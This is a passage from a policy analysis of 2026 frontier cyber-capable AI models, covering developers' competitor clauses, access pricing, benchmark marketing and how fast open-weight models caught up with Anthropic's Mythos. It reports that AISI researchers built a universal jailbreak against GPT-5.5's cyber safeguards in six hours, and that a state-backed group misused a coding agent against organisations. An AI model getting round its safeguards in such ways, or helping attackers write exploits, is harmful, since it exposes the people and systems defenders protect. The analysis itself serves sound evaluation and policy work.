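If each release raises permitted risk by 10%, the risk nearly doubles after seven releases and is more than ten times the original after 25. If four developers each released a new model every three or four months, the first doubling would take about half a year. This can happen without any company cheating, because each checks its own increase and correctly finds that it is small.

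OpenAI's clause offers some protection against this, since OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to and so shouldn't become the loosest developer. But if OpenAI's model is much better at hacking than the rival's, it could do more damage even with slightly stricter safeguards. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it rules out only a "meaningful" increase. If OpenAI decided that a 10% increase wasn't meaningful, it could allow another after the next careless release, because the announcement doesn't require it to add the increases together.

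Companies could also gradually loosen their rules without any 10% allowance, because they can't see exactly how well a competitor's safeguards work. A developer that underestimates those safeguards may loosen its own rules too far, and the competitor can then cite that decision to justify loosening its rules.

A fixed baseline avoids this because it doesn't become more lenient when a rival releases something new. Both companies already use one for biological and chemical weapons. In its legal framework, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

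The lowest hacking tier in OpenAI's legal framework includes models that offer help "equivalent to publicly available resources", but the framework sets no baseline year for that comparison. Those resources improve as developers publish more capable open-weight models, so the same description could come to cover more dangerous help. The top tier is less likely to shift because it describes a fixed ability, in much the same terms as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold.

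Fixed baselines also have a drawback. A developer that in 2026 measured its models only against the tools of 2021 would be counting help that attackers can easily get elsewhere, and could end up blocking defenders' work for almost no benefit. It is more sensible to measure both the total risk and the part that a new release adds. Anthropic partly does this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Readers of successive Risk Reports might then notice the total rising, but the policy sets no total at which Anthropic must stop.

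Stelling and colleagues found the same gap at all twelve companies, which each scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. If a company stated its limit, any later increase would at least be obvious.

### The dispute over writing such clauses

Supporters of these clauses argue that a company which holds back alone loses influence as well as sales. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes how that influence works. When recruits say they joined because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks a leading company has the most influence of this kind, but that a company further behind still has some. A developer that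 held back would therefore lose only part of its influence, which weakens the case for matching a careless rival.

A second defence of these clauses is that they are honest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent assessment, concludes that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. A promise that a company abandons at the first serious test can mislead governments into thinking they don't need their own rules.

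Critics reply that announcing such a clause makes the bad outcome more likely, because rivals learn that their looseness will be matched. Whether that encourages or deters them depends on whether they are more afraid of losing their advantage or of taking the blame alone. In the two-developer game, with the same values as before, a lone releaser scores +1 when the cost of harm is 3. If its rival is sure to match it, the score falls to −1.5, so the threat of matching deters release. When the cost is 10, matching raises the releaser's score from −6 to −5, because the two developers share the blame. The critics' worry is therefore strongest for the most harmful models, where a company that released alone would otherwise lose the most.

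The deterrent is also weak as written. OpenAI says it "may" respond after an investigation of unspecified length, so a rival could win many customers before OpenAI acts. The clause also would not deter a developer that publishes open weights and has few paying customers to lose.

GovAI worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Events so far don't show that this has happened. OpenAI's clause came ten months before the rewrite, and in August OpenAI cited Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in as its reasons for revising its framework.

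Removing the clauses wouldn't be enough to make the frameworks strict. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" in any case, because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. A developer under pressure from a rival could accept weaker evidence that its model is safe without using its competitor clause. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than a formal adjustment because the developer wouldn't have to announce it.

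## How revenue and customers shape access rules

OpenAI's competitor clause doesn't let the company loosen its safeguards just because it is losing customers. Sales can still affect who gets a cyber-capable model, because developers charge for access, choose among the organisations that want to pay, and advertise how well their models hack.

### Lobbying for access

Organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview for two months after the company announced it in April, Axios reported in June. Security companies wanted to build the strongest models into their products. They had long competed on staff, data and infrastructure, and now a firm could also fall behind because an AI company had denied it access.

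Suppose two firms test banks' systems for security flaws, and only one has Mythos. If that firm finds flaws the other misses, it will win the next contract, even if its staff are no better. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI kingmakers for this reason, but in June it was still unclear whether firms with access would build products that others couldn't match. Firms that already have access also have a reason to want few others to get it, since each new one reduces their advantage.

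Banks and governments also wanted access. The vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. British banks still had no access at the end of May. Negotiating access was a major topic at the G7 summit in June, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*.

Some of Anthropic's partners are also its competitors. Google, Microsoft and Amazon offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing members through their cloud platforms, so Google was helping to sell a model that competed with its own. Security companies face a similar conflict with their suppliers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reports that Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build OpenAI's models into their products. OpenAI also sells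 its own security tool, Codex Security. All three companies were also in Glasswing, so they have a second supplier if one withdraws its model, unlike a small firm that only one developer has approved.

### What the restricted models cost

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. They charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at five times the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then generally available. Two months later, Anthropic charged 60% less for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists a price between those two prices for the model that Daybreak Red customers get.

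The table's last column gives the cost of a hypothetical job in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million. Comparisons between companies are rough, because one model may need more tokens than another to do the same work.

| Model | Who could buy it | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Everyone | $5 | $25 | $75 |
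| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Glasswing members | $25 | $125 | $375 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Glasswing members | $10 | $50 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Everyone | $10 | $50 | $150 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber (August) | Approved Daybreak Red customers | $12.50 | $75 | $200 |

OpenAI says customers on Daybreak Blue, its lower tier of verified access, pay the ordinary rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is $30 per million output tokens. Output costs 2.5 times as much under Red. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, asks whether the premium reflects the value of the work or the liability it brings. The premium may also cover the extra training that went into the specialised model. OpenAI takes in more per token when a customer moves up to Red, while Anthropic charges the same with or without the cyber safeguards. OpenAI therefore has more to gain than Anthropic from approving an existing customer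 for greater access.

Google competes on running costs, which matter to a company that wants to scan all its code every night. Flynn promised Fairwind members that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber would write and check fixes "at a fraction of the operating cost of traditional frontier models".

One possible reason for Anthropic's price cut is that the newer model is cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos and about 5 trillion for Fable 5. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, the larger figure presumably refers to Mythos Preview.

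A sudden abundance of computing power is a less likely explanation. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected so much demand that it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge separately for it until capacity improved. It didn't make Fable 5 a standard part of its more expensive subscriptions until July 20.

Competition probably played some part in Anthropic's price cut, because its buyers had changed. In April Anthropic was selling to about 50 organisations it had picked and promised credits, but in June it was selling to everyone, including people who could easily use GPT-5.5 instead. There is little sign of a price war over the restricted models, though. OpenAI set its price for GPT-5.6 Cyber after Anthropic's cut and still charged 50% more for output than Anthropic did for Mythos 5.

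### Test scores as advertising

On June 22 OpenAI released a stronger version of GPT-5.5-Cyber and reported a score of 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real software. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. In September Google announced a score of 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported that the model had beaten Claude Mythos.

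These leads are small. CyberGym has 1,507 flaws, so OpenAI's lead of 1.8 percentage points amounts to about 27 flaws, and Google's lead over OpenAI to about nine. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague for a model to work from. It suspects that the best models already score about as high as the test allows. A buyer choosing between the three models would learn almost nothing from their CyberGym scores.

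Companies can also choose which comparisons to publish. The scores The Decoder printed for GPT-5.5-Cyber included two harder tests, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro, with no result for Mythos 5 on either. SEC-bench Pro measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities over a long search. In October Google reported a score of 88.2% on it for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it was releasing first to vetted defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Google DeepMind listed 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra and no score for any Anthropic model.

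Google followed in November with 90.5% for Gemini 4 Neon. It compared this with 88.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol rather than with OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Carbon's lead on ExploitGym, where it scored 54.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 42.4%, is better evidence of a real difference.

Advertising a model's hacking skill can put pressure on access rules. Customers who read that a model is the best at writing exploits, then find that it won't write one, have reason to complain or to apply for the version that will. A developer that wants to profit from a high score on hacking tests therefore needs to let some customers use the skill.

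### OpenAI's security business

OpenAI released four cybersecurity models in 2026, in April, June, August and November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes security as an important part of the company's plan to sell more to businesses. OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, came from the security software industry. In September the research firm Gartner forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, up from $25.9 billion in 2025.

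OpenAI advertised its November model, GPT-6 Cyber, with results on real software. Its researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits. These results are harder to dismiss than a difference of a point or two on CyberGym, but they also depend on how much time and computing power OpenAI used.

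Only a few approved Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first, but OpenAI planned to offer it to the rest within weeks. OpenAI can also earn money through its partner programme, which more than 25 security firms had joined by June. Amazon's cloud marketplace lists GPT-5.6 Cyber, which AWS says is billed by use, though customers still need OpenAI's approval.

### Customers whom Anthropic left out

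In May the French developer Mistral was discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks that lacked access to Mythos. It had already been helping its banking customers find flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos, and now it wanted a standard product it could sell more widely, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. BNP Paribas, the eurozone's largest bank, was one of several institutions helping to develop the model, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

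Anthropic's restriction on Mythos gave Mistral a group of worried customers with money to spend, but Mistral may not have been able to give them what they wanted. Its model had no release date in May, and a substitute for Mythos is hard to build. Mistral's response therefore shows that excluding customers creates demand for alternatives, but not how a developer with a comparable model would behave.

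OpenAI was better placed to serve these customers. When it released the stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, it announced wider partnerships with organisations in France, Germany, Poland, the EU, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. At the time, the White House order kept Anthropic's newest models from foreign nationals, so a European company that needed a supplier had an obvious reason to talk to OpenAI. heise online's *European answer to Mythos* mentions OpenAI's cyber model as an alternative, and notes that nobody had publicly confirmed whether European banks had direct access to Mythos.

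### Was the warning about Mythos marketing?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing two weeks after the launch. On a podcast, he called Anthropic's approach "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a bomb shelter, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also argued that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group. Index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear-based* reports him saying that OpenAI would release very dangerous models differently but would "err on the side of larger releases".

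Altman was criticising a competitor that had just taken the lead. OpenAI later did much the same with GPT-6 Cyber, giving it to a handful of customers because of how others might misuse it, so if restricting a model and warning about it is marketing, the criticism applies to OpenAI as well.

Critics without a rival product have made the same charge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the routine "scare, hype, release" and traces it to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that several people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei, went on to Anthropic. A forum post, *Against credulous AI hype*, suggests that Anthropic may have been building excitement about a model that wasn't ready, ahead of its share offering. The post was a reply to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who believed that Anthropic was giving up an enormous amount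 of revenue by holding the model back.

Amodei described the commercial cost more modestly in October. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't put one on general sale until June, when it had stronger safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. The delay was one of nine decisions that Amodei said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic over its leaked AI bill, so the post doesn't answer Altman or Marcus directly.

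Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, though it was less sure that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. This evidence doesn't support the idea that Anthropic invented the danger. Partners were using the model from April, and the public could buy one of the same class in June, which weakens the theory that Mythos Preview wasn't ready.

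A better argument for the critics is that Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve everyone in April, since it was still short in June. In that case, holding the model back cost it less than Wiblin supposed, and perhaps less than Amodei supposed. Anthropic could have had a real safety reason for the restriction and also found it commercially convenient.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to the broader charge that AI companies talk about catastrophe to promote their products. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and notes that the companies' leaders were giving these warnings before they had companies. Marcus treats the consistency of the warnings since 2019 as evidence of a routine. Alexander's argument is good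 evidence that the leaders are sincere about AI in general, but they could still exaggerate what a particular model does.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos can help sell the model even if the warning is true. If a bank believes the warning, it will want Mythos, whether or not Anthropic meant the warning as an advertisement. Altman's comparison is less fair about who paid, because Anthropic promised the first members credits to use the model.

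### Incentives to loosen and to tighten

Lost sales are the most obvious reason to loosen access. According to Amodei, rivals sometimes cite the strictness of Anthropic's biology safeguards when selling against it. Salespeople can do the same with cyber safeguards whenever a customer complains that Fable blocked a bug fix. Customers can also get changes quickly. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed within two days of Fable 5's launch to disclose the model's hidden limits, though it kept the limits in place.

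Other commercial motives favour restriction. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* argues from a public relations perspective that limiting access to a short list makes a product seem more important and its maker more responsible. It also makes any loss of control more embarrassing. The launch-day leak would have been a smaller story if Anthropic had not just publicised how carefully it was guarding the model. A company that has advertised its caution has more reason to spend money on it.

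Developers also restrict models to stop competitors from copying them. Fable 5's classifiers block suspected distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says it does this because a copy could spread the same abilities without safeguards, but the block also protects its business. Limiting a model to fewer customers also reduces the number of people who could try to distill it.

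Verified access lets a developer partly satisfy both sets of motives. It can charge security companies for a permissive model, keep the filters on for everyone else, and still describe the model as restricted. Its revenue then depends on how many applicants it approves, but careful checks take time. A developer with a backlog like Anthropic's can hire more reviewers or, at lower cost, ask applicants fewer questions.

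## How quickly rival and open-weight models catch up with a restricted one

Restricting a model protects people only until attackers can get a comparable one elsewhere. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Twenty-three days later, on April 30, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's tests. By November, anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on some of those tests.

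### The head start as a sum

A head start is the time it takes attackers to get a comparable model, minus the time defenders need to make use of theirs:

head start = catch-up time − (time to find flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes)

Suppose attackers get a comparable model after 120 days. Defenders need 30 days to find the flaws in a product, 60 to write and test the fixes, and 45 to install them on people's machines. That takes 135 days, so they finish 15 days late. If they could install the fixes in 20 days, they would finish 10 days early.

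The developer of the restricted model can lengthen the catch-up time by guarding the model well, but it can't stop a rival from building another. It also has little control over installation, which depends on thousands of separate organisations.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

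AISI's results for GPT-5.5 were very similar to Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert exercises and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 finished the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

The two scores for Mythos, 73% and 68.6%, come from AISI reports a few weeks apart. AISI probably reran the model or slightly changed the set of exercises. The April 30 scores fit a test of 21 exercises with five attempts at each. If so, five more successes in 105 attempts would have raised Mythos from 68.6% to 73%, and GPT-5.5 led by only three successes.

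The test networks had no active defenders, and the tests didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and that GPT-5.5 had now finished it in 3 of 10. That difference could easily be luck, since two models that each had a 45% chance of success would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer Mythos also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

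The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap in exploit-writing, with Mythos Preview scoring 57.2 on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scoring 40.7 (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an internal version of Mythos that was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had. In those comparisons, OpenAI had therefore caught up with the weaker version.

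GPT-5.5 was already on sale, with safeguards, when AISI published its results. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried from OpenAI's list. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. AISI's researchers specialise in this work, so few criminals could have done it as quickly. Still, a skilled attacker may have been able to use much of GPT-5.5's ability within weeks of the Mythos announcement.

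### How far ahead Mythos was

Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, a statistical analysis from May, concluded that Mythos Preview was roughly in line with the trend in AI progress. Pooling several cyber tests, it estimated that the model was about three weeks ahead of that trend, and at most two or three months. Its strongest evidence was CyberGym, where Mythos scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. It also noted that Opus 4.6 had once completed 28 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so Mythos being the first to finish was a smaller advance than it sounded.

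Epoch AI's seven-month estimate, from June, combines about fifteen tests into one index and has a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. For GPT-5.5, the lead was two or three months, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI used the stronger April version of Mythos and newer tests that, unlike CyberGym, left the best models room to score higher. Its estimate is therefore the better guide to the lead in exploit-writing, which its index mainly measures.

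Mythos may have only a small lead over earlier models at finding flaws. Glasswing partners reported many more vulnerabilities after they got Mythos, but they also had Anthropic's credits to spend on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, which suggests that earlier tools could already find most of what Mythos could, at least in curl. Few programs have been examined as closely, though, so Mythos might do much better on a hospital's old software.

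The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. This is evidence that the knowledge needed to understand those flaws is common. It is weaker evidence that small models can find them, because a model that is shown the relevant code doesn't have to search millions of lines for it. Someone could run a cheap model over every part of a program instead, but would then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos probably has its clearest advantage in this sorting, since it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

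If Epoch AI is right, restricting Mythos did more to keep attackers from writing exploits than to keep them from finding flaws.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring to use GPT-5.5, but they don't face that obstacle with an open-weight model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. In 2025 they had mostly been 6 to 10 months behind.

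The estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short exercises it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and on simulated networks it got as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks. It also warns that the estimate can't show whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

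When models improve faster, a smaller gap in months doesn't have to mean a smaller gap in ability. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, counted in human working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as a model 6 to 10 months behind can. At the faster rate, the ratio is about 1.8 to 2.8 for a model 4 to 7 months behind.

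Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for one full-length attempt on a simulated network with Opus 4.6, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if failures are partly bad luck, but they help less if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

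### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and later published its weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that on general tests that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 mostly did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Fable 5.

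Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after its release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, all of it for partial progress. It did not reach the last stage, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

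But Kimi K3 did finish the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, one that sometimes could was about to become available to download. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got much less help from them than the comparison suggests.

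Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones, including real-time antivirus software. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version. Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy.

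*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. These results concern attacks on company networks, so they don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos 5 at writing browser exploits, where Kimi K3 had been weakest.

By then the best closed models were still ahead. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models beat the Zero Energy network in every completed run. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't plant a way in. AISI concluded that open and closed models had both improved since July and that the gap between them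 had stayed about the same.

Other estimates of the gap depend on what they measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index and ranks Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares general ability and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. A general ranking can therefore make open models look closer to the frontier in hacking than they are.

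### Distillation and surrounding software

A developer can catch up faster by distilling a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. The new model then needs less trial and error to learn how to reach good answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits.

If American companies' filters block most requests for exploits, somebody copying a filtered model would get plenty of examples of good programming but few of good exploit-writing, so the copy would be better at programming than at writing exploits. The filters would then delay rivals as well as attackers. A developer could still teach the copy to write exploits separately, using a program to check whether each exploit works and rewarding the model when it does. Selling a filtered model widely could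 therefore still shorten the catch-up time by giving competitors a strong general model to copy.

People can also get more out of a weak model by building a better harness, the software around it that splits a job into steps, gives the model tools and checks its answers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* tested a tiny model with 1.2 billion parameters on a program containing nine planted flaws. With a harness that included pattern searches, hand-written attack examples and automatic crash detection, the system found all nine. Without the handmade parts, the model identified the correct line for two flaws and triggered none.

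In that experiment, most of the skill was in the harness, and the people who wrote it knew a lot about such flaws. An attacker without that knowledge couldn't get the same results just by downloading the small model. But once somebody builds a good harness, others can copy it. The same paper describes an earlier project that used software to improve the harness automatically. Using a mid-sized open model, the project found ten previously unknown flaws in a real browser, two of them critical. It ran 192 specialised chips for a week, which a government could afford but a hobbyist would find expensive.

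Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, argues that cheaper models with a good harness are about as good as Mythos at finding zero-days. He cites a Berkeley tracking project that ranks AISLE above Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the total number of zero-days. Fort is selling this approach, and the number of zero-days each company finds depends on how much it spent and where it looked. Still, his claim fits Epoch AI's view that Mythos's lead was smaller in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

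Attackers therefore catch up at different times. A well-funded group with a good harness may do so months before a criminal who relies on the model alone.

### The sum with real dates

The table uses these results in place of the invented 120 days. The third column keeps the 135 days of defensive work from the example. The last column replaces the 60 days for fixing a flaw with 34, which reduces the total to 109. Mosk cites 34 days as the average time a flaw stays unpatched after someone detects an attack on it. The median is 9 days, so a few very slow fixes raise the average. Flaws that nobody is attacking yet probably take longer to fix, because they are less urgent. The times for finding flaws and installing fixes are still illustrative.

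| How a comparable model arrives | Catch-up time in days | Head start if the work takes 135 days | Head start if it takes 109 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rival: Mythos Preview announcement to GPT-5.5 results | 23 | −112 | −86 |
| Open model, AISI's shortest gap in July (4 months) | 122 | −13 | +13 |
| Open model, AISI's longest gap in July (7 months) | 213 | +78 | +104 |
| Mythos 5 release to Kimi K3.1 Pro weights | 145 to 174 | +10 to +39 | +36 to +65 |
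| Mythos Preview announcement to Kimi K3.1 Pro weights | 208 to 237 | +73 to +102 | +99 to +128 |

The first row applies only to attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards, and only if GPT-5.5 was equal to Mythos, which it probably wasn't. The last row best describes the original Glasswing partners, some of whom were using Mythos in March, according to Mosk. The original partners had about seven months before an open model matched Mythos on simulated networks, which is within the range Anthropic predicted. Organisations that joined in June had about two months less.

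Even the favourable rows may be too optimistic about the installation of fixes. In Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. GLM-5.3 is months behind the best closed models, but writing an exploit is easier when the fix shows where to look. Attackers don't have to wait for a model like Mythos at this stage, so the time between publishing a fix and installing it is dangerous however well Anthropic guards Mythos.

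### The case for broad access and the case for delay

Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions mostly hurt defenders. Saxe says attackers already have open models only a few months behind the best, and can make them more useful by removing the safety training and adding training for attacks. In his view, they have little reason to rely on a closed model, where specialists watch for abuse and can ban them. He therefore wants companies to offer their best cyber abilities widely, with monitoring and a fast response to misuse.

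He also expects defenders to gain more than attackers from the same model, because there are more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so a better model adds less to what they can do.

Attackers don't always avoid monitored models. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations in 2025, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group presumably accepted the risk of being caught because the model was better than the alternatives. Anthropic caught the group, which supports Saxe's confidence in monitoring, but a small number of the intrusions had already succeeded. Attackers have less reason to take that risk now that open models are stronger, so Saxe's argument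 is probably more accurate today than it would have been in 2025.

His point about skilled attackers leaves out unskilled ones, who have the most to gain from an AI model that does the work for them. Some resemble the opportunistic attackers in Commey's model, who are held back by a restriction because they don't look for a substitute.

Saxe wrote on July 1 that the predicted crisis had not arrived. In October, so many critical flaws were published that people called the month Black October. At the end of the month, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The surge is weak evidence against Saxe, because published flaws would also increase if defenders were finding them first. Lambert took reports of overworked response teams as a sign that the system was working.

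The best argument for delay is that it protects more defenders even if some never finish in time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals need to install a fix, and 500 have done so by day 120 and 700 by day 150. If attackers get a comparable model on day 120, they can use the flaw against 500 hospitals, compared with 300 if they get it on day 150. The extra month protects 200 hospitals. Mosk's data on Glasswing are consistent with this, since attackers were already exploiting a smaller share of the partners' flaws when those flaws became public.

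But the delay helps those hospitals only if somebody with access is looking for flaws in the software they use. Otherwise, they still wait for a tool of their own and get nothing in return. Saxe's argument is strongest for these hospitals, while delay is easiest to justify for widely used products whose makers are already on the partner list.

Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open models. He fears that businesses will otherwise let Chinese models run commands on their servers, which he considers more dangerous than the help stronger open models would give attackers. A company could reduce that danger by publishing a model about as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would give attackers little they don't already have. Publishing one as good as Astra would eliminate the time open models need to catch up with Astra's hacking skills.

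## What defenders did with early access

The first companies to get Claude Mythos Preview quickly put it to use, and by June 2026 they were disclosing more than four times as many vulnerabilities a month as in 2025. Open-source maintainers had more trouble keeping up. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to them and knew of patches for only 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

### Comparing firms with and without access

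Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, made the most careful measurement so far by comparing firms in Project Glasswing with firms that couldn't join. Most vulnerabilities get an identifier in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list when they become public. The records show whose product has the flaw, how severe it is and often who found it. Mosk combined these records with two catalogues of flaws that attackers have used.

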